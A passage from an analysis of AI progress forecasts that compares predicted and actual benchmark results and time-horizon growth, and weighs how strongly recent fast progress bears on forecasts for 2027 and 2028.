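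Going halfway is the same as setting w = 0.5. For example, if a quantity doubles every 7 months on the old trend and every 3.5 months on the new one, it grows sixfold over 18 months on the old trend and 35-fold on the new one. Averaging the two growth rates equally gives 14-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. Todd did better on time horizons. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. He forecast six hours, which looked on track in October.

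Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that other forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. All three forecasts were also too low, but the FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was already higher than Todd's for 2026. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. By August 2026, its authors judged that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in their scenario.

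Todd's many examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because mathematics, coding and revenue all depend on the same models. One period of fast progress therefore made many forecasts too low at once, as happened with the six energy technologies in the study by Meng and colleagues. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months equally likely for the next 18 months, then saw horizons double every 3.5 months. With permanent shocks of K = 0.4 and a final horizon measured as imprecisely as Opus 4.6's, the odds in favour of the faster rate would rise to about 11 to 1. That is strong evidence that growth had not yet returned to the old rate, but much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, when Kokotajlo's limit on reinforcement learning or the compute slowdown could still take effect.
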